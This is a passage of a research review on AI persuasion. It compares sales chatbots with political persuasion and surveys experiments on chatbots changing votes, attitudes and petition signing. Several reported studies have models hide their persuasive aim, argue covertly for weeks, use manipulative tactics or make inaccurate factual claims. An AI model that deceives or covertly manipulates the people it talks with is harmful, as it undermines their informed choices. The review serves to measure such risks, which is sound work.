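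The two kinds of chatbot also had different instructions. Salvi and colleagues told theirs to favour some books over others, and it did this partly by criticising the alternatives. The shop that used Javo sold all of the products, so it had little reason to have Javo criticise any of them, and Javo's rules banned pressure tactics such as false scarcity. An agent allowed to use such tactics might sell more, at least until customers began returning products and complaining.

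Some of these differences could shrink outside the experiments. Sponsors would target the customers most likely to want their products, whereas Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random. People may also come to trust an assistant they consult every day, though they could instead become suspicious of it. The factor of 12 would largely disappear if people shopped through a chatbot. Only 8 percent of visitors talked to Javo, because it sat in a corner of a website they could use without it.

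## Why is changing a purchase different from changing a political belief?

A shopper looking for one pair of hiking boots may change her mind within minutes and buy a different pair. People rarely change political party that way. The two decisions differ in several respects, and it helps to consider these separately because some purchases resemble votes, and vice versa.

People resist political persuasion partly because they care what happens to the country and to people like them. Someone who buys the wrong boots loses $150 and gets some blisters, but voting for the wrong candidate has almost no effect on the voter's own life, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. If people considered only the consequences for themselves, they would guard against persuasion more carefully when shopping than when voting.

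She also knows more about politics than about boots. One fact about ankle support could settle her purchase, but by the end of a campaign she has heard the main arguments many times. Kalla and Broockman (2017) argue in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that by then voters have retained nearly all the information they want to.

Party support is also part of people's identity, so changing parties is more likely to upset their friends than buying different boots. The party label is also a useful shortcut for choosing candidates, because American voters increasingly agree with their own party on the issues. Learning more about the candidates therefore tends to push voters back towards the party they already supported.

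Competing messages weaken persuasion. A sales agent may have a customer's full attention until the sale, but a voter who hears a good argument often hears the reply soon after, from the news or a relative. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which one side's message had less effect, and often none, when people also heard the other side.

Political persuasion also has to last longer. A shop records a sale even if the buyer's enthusiasm fades within days, but the effect of a political message has to last until election day to change a vote. If that effect halves every two weeks, only a sixteenth is left after eight weeks.

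The last difference is whether a satisfactory substitute exists. The woman gets boots whichever brand she picks, but a voter who switches party gets different policies on almost everything. Two candidates in the same party's primary are much closer substitutes, so a voter's choice between them should be easier to influence.

### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, a standard account of when arguments persuade people and when superficial cues do. People think a message over more ("elaboration") when they are highly involved, meaning the matter is personally important to them. They then take the "central route", weighing the arguments and forming opinions that tend to last. People with little involvement usually take the "peripheral route", relying on cues such as a famous face, and form opinions that fade sooner.

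In 1983, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested the model in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They showed undergraduates a magazine ad with either strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary people. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the product was fictitious, and only the high-involvement group expected to choose that kind of product soon. The quality of the arguments affected the high-involvement students more, and the endorser affected the low-involvement students more.

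The model also applies outside shopping. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) had already tested the two routes with arguments for a position that students opposed.

The model therefore predicts that in a low-involvement decision, a cue can change the choice, better arguments will add little, and the cue's effect will be short-lived. These limits don't matter to a shop that only needs the sale. If the model is right, software that learns from cheap purchases will mostly learn to use cues, because cues change those purchases more than arguments do.

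Under the model, involved people can be persuaded, but only by arguments they find strong. Some evidence from AI chatbots fits this. In their experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. This cue made no measurable difference, with an average gap in support of 0.00 on a five-point scale and a standard error of 0.03.

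But getting people to think harder doesn't necessarily persuade more of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic AI messages on controversial American issues with messages tailored to the reader and with interactive ones designed to encourage careful thought. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the generic messages. This fits the model, since someone who thinks carefully about an argument may find a good reason to reject it.

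### The same push from different starting points

Part of the contrast between shoppers and loyal voters is a matter of arithmetic. Statisticians often describe influences on a yes-or-no choice using log-odds. If *p* is the probability that a person will do something, then:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A persuasive push adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a choice. Adding 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If an undecided shopper has a 50 percent chance of buying a particular pair, the odds are 1 to 1, and the push raises them to 1.65 to 1, a probability of about 62 percent. If a loyal voter has a 2 percent chance of switching party, the odds are 1 to 49, and the same push raises them to 1.65 to 49, a probability of about 3.3 percent.

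| Person | Chance before | Chance after a push of 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper undecided between two pairs of boots | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Shopper who usually buys the other brand | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| Voter loyal to the other party | 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 points |

The push raises the undecided shopper's chance of buying by 12 percentage points, about ten times as much as it raises the loyal voter's chance of switching. It would have to be about four times as strong to raise the voter's chance by 12 points.

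This calculation applies outside politics too. For a visitor to the boot shop's website, a 2 percent chance of buying also rises to 3.3 percent, which may help explain why ordinary ads cause so few extra sales.

The calculation assumes that a message gives everyone the same push, whatever their starting point. The push may well be weaker for committed people, who argue back or stop listening. If loyalty halved the push to 0.25, the voter's chance would rise only to about 2.5 percent.

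The shopping experiments suggest that the push varies. It was about 1.7 for readers using the chatbot that openly promoted sponsored e-books, but only about 0.25 for shoppers who chatted with Javo. Different starting points therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two results.

### Campaigning close to an election

The best evidence on entrenched choices comes from elections. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and similar studies with nine new ones of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, phones or visits a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare how that group votes with how the rest vote.

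In the existing studies, campaign contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of almost exactly zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, and the most optimistic estimate the data allowed was one in 175. Rival campaigns cannot have hidden a larger effect by replying, because their replies would have reached both the voters who were contacted and those who were not.

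The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. Kalla and Broockman ran their new studies with Working America, a national canvassing organization whose staff asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then discussed the candidates' records on it. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where party labels could not guide voters, its visits raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Across the existing studies, campaigning on ballot measures, which also carry no party label, had an average effect of 3.2 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but the confidence interval includes zero.

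When Working America visited Ohio voters in late August and early September 2016, support for the Democratic Senate candidate rose by about 6 points. The effect had disappeared by election day, and similar visits in the last weeks of the campaign had no effect, even temporarily. A shop that took orders during the August visits would have kept those sales even if the customers' enthusiasm later faded.

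Kalla and Broockman found a few exceptions, which they warn could be statistical flukes. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group surveyed voters to find those who shared its views, then wrote to them about the Republican senator's record on abortion, which many had misunderstood. The letters changed about 4 percent of votes. The campaign depended on an unusual candidate, an issue that voters cared about and an expensive search for the right people. An AI could make the search cheaper if people had already told it their views.

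Most of these experiments measured a single contact, so they could have missed small effects that add up over a campaign. The experiments also provided little evidence on television or online ads, and they predate AI that can hold a conversation.

### Removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram

A later experiment tested repeated exposure to online ads instead of a single contact. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. For six weeks, Meta showed randomly chosen participants other ads in place of all political ads. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

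Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout, campaign donations or opinions of Donald Trump. The result for opinions of Trump was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 30 points.

The estimate for votes was less precise. On Facebook, showing users the ads gained their own party about two net votes per 100 users, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out a return of 30 votes for every $1,000 spent on the ads. An earlier study of television ads estimated a return of about six votes per $1,000. Political ads could therefore be worth buying even if their effect is too small for a very large experiment to detect.

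The experiment is a weak test of how well online ads can win over opponents, because few of the ads were meant to. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent were meant to persuade. A campaign can record a donation as a conversion the same day, but it has no record of changed votes for software to learn from. This may partly explain why campaigns advertise on Facebook, a platform built for selling, more to raise money than to persuade.

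### A president and a ballot measure

In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested how conversational AI affected several political choices. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about six minutes.

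Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Cornell University, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the previous two presidential elections. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.5 points according to Waldron and by more than two according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*.

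The researchers ran a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian magazine reports an average shift of roughly 10 to 14 points, several times the effect on the presidential choice. Petrova (2025) notes in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that the measure divided people less along party lines.

Different starting points could produce a gap of this size even if the push were the same. Suppose a Trump voter's chance of voting for Harris rises from 5 to 8.9 percent, a push of about 0.6 in log-odds. The same push would raise someone's chance of supporting the ballot measure from 30 to 44 percent, a gain of 14 points. These starting points are invented, so they show only that the explanation is possible.

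The comparison is also tentative because the ballot experiment had only about 500 participants, and nobody randomly assigned them to one topic or the other. Results from abroad make the difference harder to explain by party loyalty alone. In experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, even though the candidates had party labels. Voters there may have been less settled in their views than Americans choosing between Harris and Trump. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits that explanation.

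The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or claims that looked like facts. According to Petrova, their persuasiveness fell by more than half when the researchers prevented them from using facts and evidence. This resembles Petty and Cacioppo's central route, and it suggests that an AI that argues well can persuade even committed people.

The results conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they first appear to. The American conversations took place about two months before the election, early enough for a temporary effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the shift remained a month later, which would be 1.3 points for the Trump voters. The shift was also in how warmly people rated a candidate rather than how they voted, and effects on attitudes are a poor guide to effects on behavior. Science News' *Chatbots spewing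 facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Argyle told the magazine that a chatbot changes how warmly someone feels about the opposing candidate but "doesn't change your view of your own candidate."

### When votes resemble purchases

Many political choices involve little more thought than a small purchase. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no detectable effect on either. At the end of the same visits, they left leaflets that covered a nonpartisan race for the state's Supreme Court. Support for the obscure judge they endorsed rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points. The leaflets seem to have had more effect than the conversations, although the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, and some people may have had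 the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

Small shifts in even entrenched choices can decide a close election. Suppose a candidate trails by 495,000 votes to 505,000. If a push of 0.5 reached all of the leader's voters and raised their chance of switching from 2 to 3.3 percent, about 6,300 more of them would switch. Each switch closes the gap by two votes, so the trailing candidate would win. If instead one voter in 800 switched, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess, about 630 would switch and the candidate would still lose by more than 8,700 votes. The leader could also use the same technology to win voters back.

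Some purchases are as hard to influence as a vote. People choosing a home, an operation or a pension may spend months on the decision, hear from rival sellers and ask their families. But the experiment with virtual index funds suggests that high stakes don't protect people from being influenced when they know little about the options and have no loyalty to any of them.

We can therefore predict how easily an AI will sway people better from their involvement in a choice and their existing commitment to one option than from whether the choice is commercial or political. Doubling sock sales would be little evidence that an AI can change convictions. Regularly persuading people to give up a home they loved, or a doctor they had trusted for years, would be much stronger evidence of dangerous persuasion, even if the AI made far fewer sales.

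## Does skill at changing behaviour carry over to changing beliefs?

Practice at selling could make an AI better at political persuasion, even though buying boots and changing political sides are different decisions. A system trained on conversions is rewarded for what people do, so whether its skill transfers depends partly on whether the techniques that get people to act also change what they believe. A large British experiment suggests that changing behaviour and changing beliefs often require different techniques.

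### Seven minutes and a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, run in September 2025 and March 2026, with a total of 14,779 UK adults. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organization behind it. The petitions included calls to restrict facial recognition, change the voting system and improve the lives of mother pigs. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6.

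Most people talked with a model that tried to get them to sign the petition and had been instructed not to reveal this aim. About a fifth instead talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address in the form and submitted it.

The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The first study also measured three other actions.

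| Action in the first study | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 percentage points |
| Leaving money raised in the study with the organization instead of moving it to another charity | 11.3 percentage points |
| Donating from a bonus payment | 4.9 percentage points of the bonus, or about 8 pence |
| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 clicks |

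The effects are measured in different units, but they seem to be smaller for actions that require money or effort. The extra clicking also came partly from one petition on child poverty and was no longer statistically significant when that petition was excluded.

Better tactics explain only part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. The two studies shared one prompt, which told the model to persuade with facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. Newer models or different petitions may account for that increase.

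The conversations changed attitudes too. In the second study, they raised support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18. The first study tested 15 versions of the AI, combining five models with three kinds of prompt, and the second tested eight, one for each persuasion strategy. Across versions, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

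### Facts change minds, but other tactics get signatures

The eight strategies in the second study came from research on persuasion. Some were close to ordinary sales techniques. With "implementation intentions", the model helped the person plan when, where and how to act, and with "commitment escalation" it led them from a shared value to a stated intention and then to a pledge. Others appealed to emotion, to the person's image of themselves as someone who acts on their values, or to the regret they might feel later. Two gave information, one about the issue and the other about what a single signature can achieve. The last let the model combine all of these freely.

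The combined strategy raised signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Information about the issue raised signing least, by 16.2 points, but was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. All the other strategies also raised signing, but some had no significant effect on attitudes.

The versions of the AI that participants rated as teaching them more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies. The correlations between these ratings and signing were slightly negative and not significant.

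Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from existing supporters. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. This comparison was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main results. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not account for the difference.

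### What training on sales might teach

If commerce works the same way, a system rewarded for conversions may learn mostly to activate people who are already inclined to act.

Suppose that 1,000 people visit the boot shop's website. A hundred of them already want new boots, and 20 of those buy a pair, while the other 900 are just looking. One sales agent is good at getting people to stop putting things off. It doubles the purchase rate among the hundred, which adds 20 sales. A second agent convinces 45 of the 900 that they need boots, and a fifth of those buy, which adds nine sales. Training on sales would favour the first agent's methods, even though only the second agent changed anyone's mind.

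This preference would weaken if the easy sales ran out, because further gains would then have to come from the 900. But a shop gets new visitors every day, and some arrive almost ready to buy.

Fang and colleagues' retail experiments suggest that shoppers may also need information more than petition signers do. If facts often persuade shoppers to buy, a sales agent will learn to find and present relevant facts, the same skill that changed attitudes in the petition studies. An agent selling mortgages or medical insurance would probably develop this skill more than one selling socks.

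### Weaknesses in the petition evidence

The two correlations are much less precise than the number of participants suggests, because each AI version counts as a single data point. With 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Either analysis could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

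The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced. With about 1,000 participants per strategy, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst of eight equally good strategies. The actual gap was 7.5 points, which is too large to be all chance but leaves little real variation for attitudes to correlate with. Even the weakest strategy for signing had about two-thirds of the effect of the strongest, so an AI that argues well from facts is already fairly good at getting people to act. The results are better evidence that a system can get people to act without changing their minds than that changing behaviour and changing beliefs are separate skills.

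Signing a petition is also easy. Someone asked to give up a week's wages or join a strike might need to be convinced first, and getting them to act would then require skill at changing beliefs. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to actions with higher stakes.

The tactics in the experiment came from prompts, whereas a system trained on millions of sales would find its own. Those might work on both beliefs and actions, or the system might become so specialized in closing sales that it got worse at everything else. An experiment that relies on prompts can't show which is more likely.

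A system that only mobilized people could still be dangerous. Suppose a candidate trails by 10,000 votes and has 200,000 supporters who usually stay at home. A chatbot that got 6 percent of them to vote would add 12,000 votes, enough to win the election without changing anyone's opinion. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the effect might be much smaller than in these studies. But campaigns already value this kind of influence, as their many Facebook ads asking for donations show. If sales training improves mobilization, tests that measure only opinions won't detect the improvement.

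### What carries over from one kind of persuasion to another

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on sales or clicks and then measured whether it became better at changing people's political or factual beliefs. The nearest attempt used likes on Twitter. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes training Vicuna, an open model, on companies' marketing tweets. Many of the tweets came in pairs, with the same company posting much the same message twice within 45 days and one version receiving more likes.

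Singh and colleagues then gave the model data from an Anthropic experiment in which people rated their support for a policy before and after reading an AI's argument. The model had to predict the second rating from the first rating and the argument. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real ratings, compared with 0.07 for the original Vicuna and 0.51 for GPT-4o, a much more capable model. The researchers concluded that persuasive ability learned on Twitter carries over to logical argument.

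That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Most people's second rating was probably close to their first, so a model could do well by repeating the number it had just seen. The original Vicuna's score was so low that it may have been bad at the task, and training on millions of tweets and like counts may have taught it to handle ratings. The test measured how well the model predicted people's opinions, and nobody checked whether its own arguments changed them.

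There is better evidence that persuasion training carries over from one political topic to another. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. The first used text from conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused to write persuasively. The second trained it to imitate arguments from an Anthropic collection. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more than the other.

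The researchers tested each version on 835 Americans, using ten issues from another study, such as whether to keep the penny and whether to expand the Supreme Court. Imitating persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage alone. The last stage, which most resembles conversion optimization because it used measured results, added almost nothing. But the model was small. GPT-4's arguments in the same experiment also did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects in other studies. Learning from results has worked elsewhere, although *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that it made leading models only 0.63 points more persuasive on average.

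Unwanted behaviours seem to carry over more readily. The small models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also invented more facts when they played a nutritionist advising a tired patient. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) trained a model on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader, then had it negotiate with other AIs. When the others asked it for money, it gave away 83.5 percent of what it had, up from 12.4 percent before the training. The dialogues contained almost no examples of the assistant refusing a request, so the model had apparently lost the ability to refuse. Training a sales agent could likewise produce one that customers easily talk into discounts.

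Two other projects came close to testing transfer from selling. *PersuaRL* (2026) also tried a system trained to sell motor insurance on a general negotiation benchmark, but does not claim "universal persuasion generalization". *Moloch's Bargain* trained separate models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The sales training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. But the main experiments tested each model only on the task it was trained for. Trying the sales model on the simulated voters would have been an easy first test of transfer.

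Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro promoted one side of a choice about public policy, investments or dietary supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. The model was most effective on investments, less so on policy and least effective on supplements. The researchers concluded that results in one domain do not predict results in another very well. Effects on beliefs and actions also differed. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, the model reversed more people's preferences between two supplements than the cards did, but it didn't make people significantly more willing to pay for a trial.

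These results are a good reason to test a model on each subject separately, but they don't rule out transfer. A model may be much more persuasive on one subject than another, and training it on one could still improve it on the other. The domains also differed in ways unrelated to the model's skill. For example, the supplement cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive on health. Comparing several models would be more informative because it would show whether the best at promoting investments were also the best at promoting policies.

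### How to test transfer directly

The most convincing experiment would train three copies of one base model. The first would train on real sales conversations and learn to favour replies that led to a purchase. The second would train on the same conversations after researchers shuffled the records of which ones ended in a sale, so it would pick up the same product knowledge and sales talk but learn nothing about what works. The third would train on political conversations, with measured changes of opinion as its reward, to show how much improvement is possible.

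Researchers would then give all three copies identical instructions and randomly assign people to talk with one of them, or with an AI that discussed something neutral. None of the test topics would have appeared in training. They should include a policy, a factual question with a known answer, a real petition and an unfamiliar product. The researchers would record each person's views before the conversation, immediately afterwards and a month later. They could express the result for opinions as a fraction:

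transfer = (change with sales copy − change with shuffled copy) ÷ (change with political copy − change with shuffled copy)

If the shuffled copy shifted opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, the sales copy by 9 and the political copy by 12, sales training would have added 1 point and political training 4. Transfer would be 1 ÷ 4, or 25 percent.

By the sample-size formula used earlier for attitudes, detecting a one-point difference takes 14,400 people per group. Adjusting for people's initial views would reduce this to 3,600 if those views account for three-quarters of the variation in final views. The four groups would then need 14,400 people in total, about as many as took part in the petition studies. At the $2.39 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation on Prolific, recruitment would cost about $34,000, not counting the training or the follow-up survey.

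The pattern across outcomes would be as informative as the fraction.

| Sales copy compared with shuffled copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sells no better | The training failed, so the test can't measure transfer |
| Sells better, with no other difference | The skill is specific to selling |
| Sells better and gets more signatures from supporters, but changes no more opinions | It learned to mobilize people |
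| Sells better and changes more opponents' opinions, with the difference still present a month later | It learned a general skill at persuasion |

Javo's developer could run a simpler version now, because Javo and the open model it started from both exist. Asking each to argue for the same policies would show whether sales training had made a difference. The shuffled copy is still needed to tell whether that difference came from learning what sells or from imitating millions of human sellers.

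Such an experiment measures what a model can do once somebody has agreed to talk about politics. A model's influence in everyday use could be far smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used the researchers' own chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten users in the first group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

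If sales training doubled both effects, eight weeks of quiet argument would move people by only about 0.07 standard deviations, or two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30. But a good salesperson also knows when to bring something up, and the chatbot's main difficulty was finding chances to make its argument. A sales-trained model might find more of them, so a full test of transfer should include several weeks of ordinary use as well as a single assigned conversation.

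## Is there a ceiling on how far people can be persuaded?

Even if an AI's skill at selling carries over to politics, its effect there may be limited. The best human persuaders could already be close to the limit of what anyone can achieve. Influence could also be limited, because even a brilliant argument would change little if few people heard it, the most committed rejected it and everyone else soon returned to their old views. Experiments since 2024 have refuted the idea that human skill is near the limit, at least in written conversation, but they are much weaker evidence against a limit on influence.

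### Why people might be hard to move

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that evolution made people hard to fool. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that communication lasts only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If listening to one another had harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop. Humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, so they must be fairly good at judging which claims to accept. Mercier calls this ability "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the argument and consider who is vouching for it. If they can't tell whether to trust something, they mostly ignore it, so a large amount of polished AI propaganda should make them more stubborn.

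The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that on this view AI would never be much more persuasive than the most charismatic humans. Mercier agreed, mainly because attention is scarce. Even if an AI could write a more persuasive book than any human author, he said, "five people are going to read the book", and those readers would probably already have strong views.

One objection is that vigilance evolved in small groups whose members knew each other. Wiblin compared modern persuasion to junk food, which exploits tastes that once served people well. Mercier replied that overweight people typically eat only about 10 percent more than they need, even when surrounded by cheap calories. He meant this to be reassuring, but a small daily excess can make someone seriously overweight, and small daily influences on belief might build up in the same way.

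Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, rely more on the record of past campaigns. They argue that the effects of political messages are "small and likely to remain so in the future", with or without AI. In one experiment they cite, Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay say such effects are small because people have long-standing political loyalties, have little attention to spare and adjust their beliefs only slightly when they learn something new.

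Most of this record concerns one-way messages, and Mercier concedes that conversation is different. He expects the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive in person than in his books, because he could respond to each reader's objections. Mercier also thinks support for gay marriage grew partly because people kept hearing arguments from family, friends and colleagues. He found it hard to imagine how such conversations could be produced on a large scale, but chatbots now hold millions of them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* disagrees with Mercier and predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes.

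### The ceiling that researchers predicted in 2024

An early experiment seemed to support the sceptics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues, then tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size:

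effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(size ÷ 37.9 billion)

The effect is measured in percentage points, and a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. By this formula, a model with 37.9 billion parameters moves readers by 5.8 points, one ten times as large by 8.7 points, and one a hundred times as large by 11.6 points.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, since it keeps rising ever more slowly. The researchers still expected one because larger models did better largely by more reliably writing coherent text that argued for the assigned side, and the leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic. After an adjustment for these two factors, size made no significant difference. The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

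The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its most advanced models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo and each participant read only one message. Its prediction has held up fairly well for single messages. In a later British experiment, 200-word messages by GPT-4o and the much larger GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.1 and 6.9 points, respectively. But conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did.

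### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Those British figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared several ways of making the models more persuasive.

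| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 points |
| The same software, added to leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
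| Personalization | 0.4 points |

Larger models are still more persuasive, but other factors matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and differ in their post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain projected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive through a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

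The reply-picking software is the closest of these methods to conversion optimization, but it aims to change an opinion instead of making a sale. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. The researchers think the method can do more than their results show, because their reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions.

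The small gain from personalization is evidence against the fear that AI will find the perfect argument for each individual. However, the models were given only each person's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant that somebody has used for years would have much more information about them.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. These persuasive versions made more factual claims, about 22.5 per conversation compared with 5.6. Each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so the difference in claims could account for most of the gain:

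(22.5 − 5.6) × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 of the 6.5 extra points

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Fact-checking software rated 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive conversations as inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Yet the false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If false claims are a by-product of making as many claims as possible, a developer could penalize them without losing much persuasive power. Javo's low rate of unsupported claims suggests that this can work in sales.

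### Newer models against campaign ads

Unlike the *Science* study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, in the first of two experiments with a total of 19,145 Americans. In August 2025, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four leading models raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the models' average effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, but an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment put the effect of a campaign ad at 5.9 points.

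Chatbots had no consistent advantage over campaign ads in that earlier experiment, so newer models seem to have gained one. Part of that advantage may come from length, since the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, while a 60-second ad has room for about 150.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested four models that each argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was the same on both issues. Small changes between experiments mean little, since Grok 4's effect on opinions of the minimum wage was 12.7 points in August and 10.7 in November.

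Chen and colleagues also found that facts don't always help persuade people. With the kind of instructions that worked best in the *Science* study, GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0, while Claude's and Grok's rose slightly. In the transcripts, named sources and numbers were barely associated with how far people's opinions moved. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest association. But a chatbot may urge action mostly when people already seem to be changing their minds, so the urging may not have caused the change.

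### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The contest between AI and champion debaters is a much stronger test of whether persuasive skill has a ceiling than a 30-second ad. From October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which humans or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy questions. Everyone communicated by text, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information.

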